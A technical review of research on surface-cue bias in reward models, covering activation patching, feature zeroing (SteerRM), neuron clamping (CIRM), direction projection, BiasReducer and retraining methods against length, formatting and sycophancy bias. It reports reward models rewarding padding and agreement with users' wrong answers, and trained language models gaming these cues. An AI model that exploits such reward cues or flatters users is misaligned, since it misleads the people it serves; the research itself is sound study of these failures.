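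Swapping the residual stream at particular positions would be more informative. At the start of the network, the changed tokens carry the whole difference between the two answers. After the last layer, the last token carries all of the difference that affects the score. Patching these positions separately at each layer would show when the information moves from the changed tokens to the last token. If the effect of bold text reached the last token by layer 5 and the effect of a factual error only by layer 20, formatting would have a separate, earlier route to the score. If both arrived in the same middle layers, it would matter much less that formatting features appear in early layers.

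A control with unrelated text would show how much of an effect comes from disruption alone. Researchers could replace layer 0's output with its output on a random passage of the same length, or on another answer with the same score. If the score still fell by about 30 points, the original effect would have little to do with the rejected answer. When Labiosa and colleagues ran a similar control, inserting random activations into Qwen2.5-14B, the model still recovered 20.5% of its failed answers, which makes its other recovery rates harder to interpret. Nadaf's library can also flag patched activations that are unlike those of ordinary answers.

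Effects should also be compared with the gap between the two answers:

relative effect = change in score from the swap / original gap.

A value of 1 means the swap removes the whole preference. A value well above 1 means the patched answer scored far below the rejected one, which suggests disruption. For a pair with Skywork's average helpfulness gap, the effect of the first MLP would be 30.31 / 6.4, or about 4.7. The library can calculate this ratio for each pair, but averaging the ratios would be risky because a gap close to zero makes the ratio enormous. Dividing the total effect across all pairs by the total gap would be more stable.

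Swapping single neurons or features would separate the effects of properties represented in the same layer. For example, one could take the bold-marker feature that Sun and colleagues found in layer 3, set only that feature to its value for the plain version of an answer, and compare the effect with that of swapping randomly chosen features that are equally active. Researchers have already run a related test in which they suppress such features altogether.

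Causal tests of selected neurons are feasible on a much larger scale than three pairs. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. In each model, they zeroed the 10% of neurons that were most active on the relevant data, with randomly chosen neurons as a baseline. Accuracy on harmlessness tasks fell by 12 points on average in models trained for harmlessness, and accuracy on helpfulness tasks fell by 7 points in models trained for helpfulness.

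General damage to a model can also look like a specific effect. Removing the selected neurons from the models trained for harmlessness raised their accuracy on one set of easy helpfulness comparisons from 17.8% to 35.4%. Guessing would give 50% on these comparisons, so anything that weakens a model's preferences in general would also raise its accuracy from 17.8%. Tanwar and Atanasova take gains like this as evidence that the neurons suppress helpfulness, but a rise above 50% would be much better evidence, as would a comparison with removing random neurons on the same task.

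The remaining experiment would separate direct effects from mediated ones. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect of a swap as the change in the output when all other components keep their original values. A formatting signal in layer 3 probably has almost no direct effect, so researchers need to find out which later components pass it on. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, identifies them by letting a swap affect one chosen later component at a time. Researchers could change this signal while holding the outputs of layers 10 to 20 fixed. If the score changed as much as before, those layers would play no part in weighing the formatting. If the score no longer changed, the signal would depend on those layers to reach it.

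Researchers should then run the same swap on correct and incorrect versions of each answer. If early layers alone determined how much bold text affects the score, bold text would add about the same number of points to both versions. A much larger increase for one version would mean that some part of the network was combining the formatting with information about whether the answer is right.

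## What happens when the surface signals are removed inside the model?

If a reward model uses a surface cue, removing the cue's signal from its activations should change the verdicts where the cue matters and not the others. Researchers have removed such signals in the first layers, in neurons across the whole network, and after the last layer. These experiments are the best available test of whether a model uses a cue, because they target chosen signals and cover thousands of comparisons rather than three pairs of answers.

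### Zeroing ten formatting features

SteerRM, the method of Sun and colleagues, edits the residual stream while the reward model processes an answer. At each layer that contains a chosen feature, a sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features. The program sets the chosen ones to zero, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations from the rest. For each model, Sun and colleagues zeroed the ten features that ranked highest for responding to Markdown, all of them in the first ten layers. Accuracy on RM-Bench changed as follows, in percentage points:

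| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Hard accuracy after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | -5.0 | -0.8 | +9.2 | 56.5 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | -6.7 | -2.2 | +7.4 | 54.9 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | -5.6 | -0.7 | +7.3 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | -4.2 | -1.5 | +3.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | -3.6 | -0.7 | +6.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | -5.5 | -0.2 | +10.3 | 44.2 |
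| Mean | -5.1 | -1.0 | +7.3 | 53.5 |

This pattern is expected if the ten features carry part of a preference for formatting. The models lose an advantage when the correct answer has the richer style, gain when the wrong answer has it, and change little when the styles are equal. The Gemma-based model showed the same pattern. Its Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, and its Normal accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

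The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points. On the rough scale used earlier, where correctness counts for about 0.65, the advantage of the richer style fell from about 0.64 to 0.43. Ten early features account for about a third of the effect of style on RM-Bench. Their share of the effect of Markdown alone could be larger, because the richer answers are also longer, and in one of the three Hard pairings neither answer has any Markdown. The score gap between the Markdown and plain versions of the same answer would measure this more cleanly. Sun and colleagues define their goal as reducing that gap, but they report benchmark accuracies instead.

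The edit skips special tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn. A reward model usually takes its score from one of these tokens, so the edit must work through attention, by changing what later layers collect from the ordinary tokens.

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the test in which they had added politeness markers to wrong answers. Zeroing politeness features raised the Skywork model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.0%, about its level without the markers. The test has only 200 comparisons, so the gain is ten more correct verdicts.

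### Could general damage explain the gain?

As in the experiment by Tanwar and Atanasova, random damage could raise an accuracy that starts below 50%, but only up to 50%. Five of the six models ended above 50% on Hard, one of them only barely, and two had started above it. Random damage would also have lowered Normal accuracy by more than one point.

A second possible cause is that the autoencoder replaces all the activations with an imperfect copy, which by itself shifts the Skywork model's scores by about a point. Sun and colleagues report no accuracy figures for this replacement alone or for zeroing ten random features.

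Their test of sample size partly makes up for this. When they chose the features from 100 pairs of answers instead of 500, six of the ten were the same, but Hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, and Easy and Normal changed by less than one point. With 50 pairs, Hard accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while Easy fell by 8.1 and Normal by 4.6. So rebuilding the activations and zeroing ten features doesn't by itself raise Hard accuracy by nine points. The comparison also suggests that a few features produce most of the effect, since replacing four of the ten removed nearly all of it.

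*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a cleaner procedure. It subtracts only the contribution of the chosen features:

edited h = h - (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...),

where f is a feature's activation and d its direction. Anything the autoencoder fails to capture stays in place. The study also removes an equal number of random features as a control. Among the experiments on reward models, the one by Tanwar and Atanasova has a comparable baseline of random neurons. Sun and colleagues, Shinoda and colleagues and Fein and colleagues report no random control for their edits.

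### Subtracting the raw difference

Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit without an autoencoder. At each layer they averaged the difference between the activations for Markdown and plain answers, and subtracted that average from the activations of every answer:

edited h = h - d, where d = average of (h for Markdown - h for plain text).

Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the raw difference mixes formatting with content, and that removing the bias requires sparse features.

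Another problem is that the edit seems to have overshot in two of the models, Skywork and URM. In Skywork, Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% while Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, and URM changed in almost the same way. A model that could no longer judge would score near 50% on both, but these two strongly preferred the plainer answer after the edit. The residual stream carries the difference forward from layer to layer, so subtracting it at one layer after another can remove the same difference several times.

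The edit also subtracts the same vector from both answers. If the rest of the network were linear, both scores would change by the same amount and no ranking would change. A fairer comparison would remove from each answer only its own component along d. Fein and colleagues did this for other cues at the end of the network, without an autoencoder, and lost little accuracy, so sparse features don't seem to be necessary in general.

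### The same features have different effects in different models

Sun and colleagues used the same autoencoders for all six models, so a feature corresponds to the same direction in each. They took the ten features chosen for Skywork and zeroed them in the other five models. The table compares this with zeroing each model's own top ten, again in percentage points:

| Reward model | Easy, own features | Easy, Skywork's features | Hard, own features | Hard, Skywork's features |
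|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | -6.7 | -11.9 | +7.4 | +8.6 |
| URM | -5.6 | -11.2 | +7.3 | +14.2 |
| Base-RM-RB2 | -4.2 | -13.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| Instruct-RM-RB2 | -3.6 | -14.8 | +6.3 | +8.2 |
| Tulu | -5.5 | -37.7 | +10.3 | +28.4 |

The edit lowered the Tulu model's Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and raised its Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, so the model now did slightly better when the wrong answer had the richer style than when the right answer did. Its Normal accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 63.4%, which means the edit removed something useful along with the bias. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu also used these features to assess clarity or structure.

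Removing the same ten directions raised Hard accuracy by 1.3 points in one model and 28.4 in another. The models share the features but rely on them to very different degrees, most likely because their later layers and reward directions weight the same early signal differently. Preference training might also have made the features stronger in some models.

Skywork's features also lowered Easy accuracy more than each model's own features did, even though the model's own features had ranked highest for responding to Markdown. How strongly a feature responds to a cue is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the score.

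### Fixing neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues call their method CIRM, for causal intervention for reward models. It leaves the chosen neurons in place but gives them the same activations for every answer. Let m(x) be the activations of these neurons when the model processes answer x. An ordinary comparison of two answers measures what causal analysis calls the total effect:

total effect = r(x₁, m(x₁)) - r(x₂, m(x₂)).

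CIRM replaces m(x) with a fixed set of values m*, which gives the controlled direct effect:

controlled direct effect = r(x₁, m*) - r(x₂, m*).

Suppose a score equals accuracy plus 0.1 times the activation of a neuron that tracks bold text. A false answer with an accuracy of 0 and an activation of 12 scores 1.2, and a true answer with an accuracy of 1 and an activation of 0 scores 1.0. The total effect favours the false answer by 0.2. With the neuron fixed at 4 for both, the scores are 0.4 and 1.4, so the true answer leads by 1.0. Any other fixed value would give the same lead here, but the value would matter if bold text raised the score more for accurate answers than for inaccurate ones. Shinoda and colleagues fixed each neuron at its median activation over 500 examples, which worked better on the benchmarks than fixing it at zero.

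In the leaf example, CIRM lowered the false answer's score by 0.094 and the true answer's by 0.016. The true answer then led by 0.0625, which is probably four times the smallest step the number format allowed.

An automatic search set the number of neurons by trying 100 of 16,807 possible settings on the same 500 examples used to find the neurons. It selected 21,500 neurons for the GRM model (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 for FsfairX (0.085%). The method can choose neurons from any layer, so the edit is not limited to early layers.

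The simplest alternative ignores the network's internals and subtracts 0.001 points from the score for every character in the answer. These are the accuracies for FsfairX, in %:

| Test | Unedited | CIRM | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, better answer is shorter | 77.93 | 78.02 | 85.12 |
| RewardBench, better answer is longer | 95.14 | 95.25 | 93.45 |
| RewardBench, all | 86.68 | 86.80 | 89.67 |
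| RM-Bench Easy | 88.43 | 88.95 | 82.39 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 75.74 | 75.74 | 77.11 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 49.82 | 49.04 | 59.55 |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the trade-off of the length penalty, which loses accuracy where the longer answer is better. But CIRM changed FsfairX very little. Its accuracy rose from 77.93% to 78.02%, probably a difference of one comparison out of about 1,200. The length penalty gained 7.2 points on the same comparisons and lost 1.7 points on those where the better answer was longer.

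The gain from the penalty shows that FsfairX had a substantial length bias. CIRM held constant the 1,000 neurons that track length most closely, most of them in early layers, but the bias remained almost intact. Either the score depends little on these neurons, or other neurons carry the same information and compensate. In both cases, the clearest early signals of length do not determine FsfairX's verdicts.

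In the GRM model, where CIRM fixed eleven times as many neurons, Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. The length penalty raised it to 51.3%.

### Better results after preference training

The effects look larger in language models trained on preferences from the edited reward models. Shinoda and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the answers that each reward model had scored highest and lowest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

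| Trained model and reward model | Length-controlled win rate: unedited / CIRM / penalty (%) | Raw win rate: unedited / CIRM / penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5 / 41.9 / 44.5 | 47.5 / 50.1 / 40.2 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 / 39.5 / 44.0 | 49.7 / 51.2 / 46.9 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8 / 59.2 / 61.5 | 57.2 / 56.6 / 50.0 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 / 57.8 / 61.0 | 58.6 / 60.5 / 54.6 |

CIRM improved the length-controlled win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four cases, and the length penalty improved it more. CIRM did better than the penalty on the raw win rate every time, but that measure favours longer answers, so it is the weaker test of a length correction. The penalty may have overcorrected, though, because Gemma's answers were shorter after training with the penalised GRM scores than before any of this training.

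CIRM's gains with FsfairX probably do not come from removing bias. In the preference data that FsfairX labelled, the longer answer won 63.2% of the time without the edit and 63.4% with it. For bold text, the share rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. When Shinoda and colleagues edited every group of neurons except the length neurons, leaving four groups, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 37.1%, slightly below the result with no edit. Differences of one or two points may be variation between training runs. The GRM data did become less biased. The longer answer's share of wins fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share for the answer with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%.

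The length penalty seems to have had the side effect of increasing Gemma's use of exclamation marks. Its answers to a set of test questions averaged 0.50 exclamation marks after training with the unedited GRM scores and 0.66 after training with the penalised scores. Lamparth and colleagues would call this substitution, if the increase is more than chance.

### Neurons or autoencoder features?

Recent work weakens the case for blaming CIRM's weak effect in FsfairX on its use of neurons as units. That case rests on the usual argument for autoencoders, which is that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so holding it fixed removes too much of some and too little of others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. Anthropic researchers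 reported in November 2026, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

The result of Arora and colleagues may not apply to length in FsfairX, because most of the neurons that track length are in the attention query projections rather than the MLPs. SteerRM also selects its targets using matched pairs, whereas CIRM uses correlations. Running both selection procedures on the same neurons would show which difference matters.

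### Removing a direction after the last layer

Fein and colleagues intervened at the other end of the network. They took the final residual stream at the last token for padded and for short correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, and calculated the difference between the two averages:

p = average h for padded solutions - average h for short solutions, scaled to length 1.

They then removed each answer's component along p, an operation called null-space projection:

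edited h = h - (p·h)p.

If p = (1, 0) and h = (4, 1), the edited vector is (0, 1). With a reward direction of w = (0.5, 2), the score falls from 4 to 2. Because the score is a dot product, changing the reward direction instead would have the same effect:

w·(h - (p·h)p) = (w - (w·p)p)·h.

No earlier layer changes, and the network still registers length exactly as before. The edit only stops the score from depending on p.

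This removed much of the length effect on school mathematics. In DeBERTa, the advantage of padded correct solutions over short ones shrank from 34.2 points to 0.8. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, padded solutions had a disadvantage, which shrank from 25.0 points to 6.4. The correction was weakest for Skywork-Llama-8B, where the disadvantage shrank from 7.5 points to 5.5. Accuracy on the short solutions changed by less than one point in the four newer models, but DeBERTa's fell from 49.5% to 45.8%.

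The direction came from mathematics problems, but removing it also reduced DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, from 0.611 to 0.067. In the newer models, which had penalised padding, the same edit left the correlation roughly unchanged or increased it, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues regard this as the intended correction of an excessive penalty. But longer answers already scored higher on these prompts, so correcting for padding in mathematics does not necessarily make a model neutral about length elsewhere.

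Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than 2.2 points. The formal test for harm from the edit was lenient because it allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard.

Removing a separate direction for hedging had a larger effect. It reduced the penalty for hedging a correct answer from an average of 22.6 points to between -3.6 and 1.8, depending on the model. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong GSM8K answer higher in 0.7% of comparisons before the edit and 60.2% after it. The edit also weakened a reasonable preference. On questions where the model recognised the correct answer, it scored the direct version above the hedged one in every case before the edit, but in only 59.9% of cases afterward.

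### Choosing among 64 answers

Best-of-N sampling is a harder test, because even a small remaining bias can decide which answer wins. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. They built a new length direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 other prompts. After they projected this direction out, the average absolute correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the edited version's choices had a length-controlled win rate above 50% against the unedited version's. The rates ranged from 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, the one exception, to 54.4% for DeBERTa.

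On GSM8K, where correctness is easy to check, the same correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all the accuracy gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points because they had shown little length bias within a prompt and so had little room to improve.

Fein and colleagues compared the projection with locally weighted regression, which estimates how the average score varies with length and subtracts that trend. The regression reduced the correlation across all prompts pooled from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts was 0.116, slightly higher than before the correction. A correction can therefore look successful in pooled data and still fail when the reward model is used to choose between answers to the same prompt.

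### Biases that a single direction does not remove

Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question and measured how often reward models scored agreement highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer and the models could identify the correct one, they scored agreement highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Projecting out a direction that separates agreement from disagreement did not fix this sycophancy.

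This reduced harmful agreement in many cases, but it usually reduced helpful agreement too. For Skywork-Llama-8B on BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 30.5% to 17.7%. On questions the model got wrong by itself, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 35.9% to 16.0%. Both measures got worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

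A further test helps explain the failure. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final activations, removed the direction it had found, and trained a second classifier on what remained. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first classifier scored 0.996 at separating padded from short solutions in AllenAI-Llama-8B and the second scored 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the linear information about padding. But at separating harmful from helpful agreement, even the first classifier scored only between 0.491 and 0.771 across the five models. No direction represents harmful agreement cleanly, so removing one can't correct it without affecting agreement in general.

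Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant to linear removal, but the evidence for that is weaker. The first classifier scored between 0.659 and 0.850 on style and the second between 0.534 and 0.621, so one direction held most of what a linear classifier could detect. They count position among the simple biases, even though for two of the five models the first classifier scored lower on position than its lowest score on style across all five.

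### Why a successful early edit does not locate the decision

*BiasReducer* changes nothing but the reward direction, and it raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8% on average across five reward models. That gain of 8.3 points is similar to SteerRM's 7.3, although the models differ. For each of seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence, the method finds a direction C along which the final residual stream varies with the attribute. It then reduces the reward direction's component along C:

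new w = w - λ × (w·C)/(C·C) × C.

The method uses the strength λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on separate preference data by more than a set limit. For each benchmark, it combines the edits for the attributes that seem to influence the scores most.

The choice of direction matters a great deal. With a single edit per benchmark, the direction C raised Hard accuracy by 6.2 points, while the direction that the method's own autoencoder uses to represent the same attribute raised it by only 0.5. This comparison is also a partial control, since it shows that changing w along an arbitrary direction related to a cue is not enough. C may do better partly because it is broader and includes whatever else varies with the attribute in ordinary answers.

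The main results don't include Easy accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the gain on Hard comes from a general shift towards plainer answers. Training language models with the edited scores gives some reassurance. When Qwen3-4B was trained with the edited version of one reward model, its answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and an independent judge rated their quality 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29.

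Editing either early or late layers can thus reduce the same kind of bias. Suppose layer 3 detects bold text, layer 12 carries the signal to the last token, and layer 29 converts it into points. Removing the signal at any of these layers would remove the points. SteerRM's success shows that the early features are part of the route from formatting to the score, but it doesn't show that the early layers determine how many points formatting is worth.

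The late edits also suggest that early layers don't settle the model's verdict. Fein and colleagues removed most of DeBERTa's length correlation, and much of the padding penalty in three of the newer models, with little loss of accuracy. They couldn't have done this if the early layers had already merged length and quality into a single verdict. In these models, information about length was still largely separable from information about quality after the last layer, and the reward direction determined how much length affected the score.

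## Can training make a reward model stop relying on surface cues?

The edits described so far correct a reward model after it has learned to favour length or bold text. Training could instead keep it from learning that preference, or teach it a different one. Several methods lead language models to write shorter answers that judges like at least as much. It is much less certain whether the reward models then rely less on surface cues in general, because correcting for length can change how confident or flattering the answers are.

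### How a small skew in the data grows

Lamparth and colleagues cite estimates that choosing the longer answer matches people's choices 57.1% of the time in Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and 57.7% of the time in PRISM, another preference dataset. If a reward model learned nothing from such data except that the longer answer wins 57% of the time, the length bonus that minimises its loss would be the score difference whose sigmoid is 0.57, which is ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28 points. More data of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise.

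Reinforcement learning then magnifies the bonus. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. The ideal result of this training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β).

Suppose the model is equally likely at first to write either of two equally good answers, and the longer one scores 0.28 higher. If β is 0.1, training makes the longer answer exp(2.8), or about 16, times as likely as the shorter one. The data favored the longer answer 57% of the time, but when the trained model writes one of the two, it writes the longer one 94% of the time. Real training usually doesn't go this far, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

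In *BiasReducer*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the scores of an unedited reward model built on Mistral 7B, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The average answer grew 21%, from 274 to 331 words. An independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, raised its rating for unnecessary verbosity from 0.53 to 0.74 but its rating for quality only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. Answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct grew less, from 301 to 318 words.

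### Pairs that hold length or content fixed

One remedy is to add training pairs in which length no longer predicts the preferred answer. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details.

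Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. The method shortens A to about the length of B and scores the pair again. If B now scores higher, the verdict has flipped. Kim and colleagues called a pair length-biased when more than half of its rewrites flipped the verdict, and 47.4% of 49,861 pairs met this criterion. The share is probably lower in ordinary preference data, because they had selected pairs whose preferred answer was clearly longer.

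For each biased pair, they trained the model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content.

The new label, that B is better, comes from the reward model itself, not from a person. If shortening A removed something useful, the original preference for A may have been right. A classifier checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning, but it rejected only about 2,000 of 474,000.

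The table shows accuracies (in %) for a 3-billion-parameter reward model before and after this training. The LoRA version trained only a small set of added weights. Guessing would give 50% on every row.

| Test | Before | After full training | After LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8 | 49.1 | 73.2 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 48.5 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4 | 52.9 | 33.2 |
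| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0 | 49.5 | 42.7 |
| Pairs where people preferred the shorter answer | 24.9 | 49.3 | 24.8 |

Full training removed the strong preference for longer answers, but it left the model close to guessing on every test, including ordinary chat, where it had been fairly good. A model with no preferences would get almost the same results. The last test also can't detect overcorrection, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

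The language model trained on the new scores nevertheless had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19.0% for the same model trained on the old scores, and its answers were 45% shorter. The new reward model may be better at comparing this language model's own answers than at judging benchmark pairs. A small, weak model may also simply write better when something stops it from rambling.

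### Fitting the length curve and restoring length where it helps

A fixed penalty per token can fully correct length bias only if the bias grows steadily with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bias levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens. Suppose length adds one point to the reward over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards. A penalty of half a point per 100 tokens would then leave a 100-token answer's score half a point too high and a 400-token answer's score one point too low.

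Their method, FiMi-RM, fits the curve and trains the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with the curve. Lamparth and colleagues report that length-controlled win rates rose and answers became shorter in all seven settings tested, while accuracy on preference data changed by less than a point. They give no error estimates. The fitted curve also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so removing its effect may remove some of the reward for detail.

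Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, address this problem with a method called ALBM. It splits the score into two parts and lets the prompt determine how much length counts:

score = quality part + weight(prompt) × length part.

A request for a detailed guide could get a high weight, while a yes-or-no question could get a weight near zero. GPT-4o compared answers from two models trained with reinforcement learning, one using ALBM and the other using uncorrected scores. It preferred the ALBM model's answers in 37% of comparisons and the other model's in 28%. The ALBM model's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261.

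The same researchers tried balancing the training data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. The resulting model won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, and its answers fell from 198 tokens to 125. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, balancing more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. These results suggest that reward models should still use length where it is useful, although the ALBM result comes from a single training run.

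### What a guarantee depends on

Some methods come with a proof that they remove spurious cues. *RRM* (2025) adds training pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt, and always labels that answer the loser. A well-formatted answer to the wrong prompt therefore loses, which trains the model not to rely on formatting alone.

Lamparth and colleagues list three conditions under which this method breaks the link between cue and label. The assumed causal diagram must be correct, the statistical patterns in the data must reflect it, and an answer written for another prompt must be a worse answer to this one. The last condition can fail when the answer is a polite refusal, which may suit many harmful prompts equally well. *RRM* raised a trained model's length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

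Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that two sets of hidden factors generate each text, one spurious and one relevant to quality. They prove that a model can recover the relevant factors if their assumptions about how the factors produce the data hold. Such assumptions are hard to check for real answers because preference labels record which answer won but not why. Lamparth and colleagues also found no result in the paper that isolates the method's effect on the quality of a trained language model's answers.

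### Editing the reward direction instead of retraining

*BiasReducer*, which changes only the reward direction, did better on average than two kinds of retraining. One was based on *RRM*, and the other used rewritten pairs that strengthen or weaken a single attribute. These are the average gains in accuracy over five reward models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | *RRM*-based retraining | Retraining on rewritten pairs | *BiasReducer* |
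|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard split | 4.2 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 4.8 | 4.2 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 4.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The comparison somewhat favors *BiasReducer*, which uses each benchmark's answers and scores, though not its labels, to choose which attributes to correct. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the score varies with them and by how much the correction would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. A fixed correction chosen without access to the benchmarks gained 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points, so on JudgeBiasBench most of the advantage came from adapting to the benchmark.

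The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict raised average accuracy from 32.8% to only 50.8%, about chance level. On these pairs, where style conflicts with human preference, the edited models mostly stopped favoring style, but on average they still couldn't pick out the answer people preferred. InternLM2-7B was an exception, reaching 69.6%.

### Correcting one cue can shift another

Lamparth and colleagues argue generally against correcting one cue at a time, because surface cues correlate with each other and some partly reflect quality. A length penalty removes one way of raising the score but leaves the others. It can also affect other cues. Hedging, for example, takes extra words, and reward models already tend to penalise it, so a length penalty further discourages the language model from expressing doubt.

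Their formal version starts with a correction of the form

corrected score = score - g × length.

Here g is the weight of length in a regression of the score on all the measured cues, using a fixed set of test answers. In the same regression, the corrected score no longer depends on length. But a language model trained on the corrected score writes different answers, in which the cues may be related differently.

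Classifying the outcome requires training one language model on the original score and another on the corrected score, then measuring how average true quality and the average level of each of the other spurious cues change from the first model to the second.

| True quality | Other spurious cues stay the same | Another spurious cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
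| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test set can't always tell successful correction, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection apart, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a reward model with a simple score:

score = length + confidence + quality.

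The correction removes length. In the starting language model's answers, each of the three features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under the ideal training formula given earlier, removing length changes the other averages as follows:

change in confidence = -(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in quality = -(correlation of length and quality) / β.

With β = 1, four starting models give four different outcomes:

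| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | -0.5 | -0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in their starting language model. They use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so each benchmark score is the same in all four.

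In the case of harmful substitution, confidence oddly falls together with length. The word "substitution" suggests that the language model relies more on another cue, but the definition counts a shift in either direction. The proof doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. If the correlation between length and confidence were -0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the rest of the argument would still hold.

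The theorem shows that a fixed benchmark can miss these differences, but not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning. So benchmark accuracy predicts training results fairly well, but reward models with similar accuracy can still produce quite different language models.

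### Does substitution happen in real training?

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. At the highest setting, cutting 34 tokens from an answer reduces the penalty by 2.7 points.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
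|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and did not lower multiple-choice accuracy, but the model got many more factual questions wrong. This did not happen when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty is the likely cause. The size of the drop is uncertain. At the highest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52.

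Whether this is substitution or overcorrection depends on a small rise in the model's stated confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mainly because accuracy fell by 0.15. Confidence rose by only 0.04, though that rise is statistically significant.

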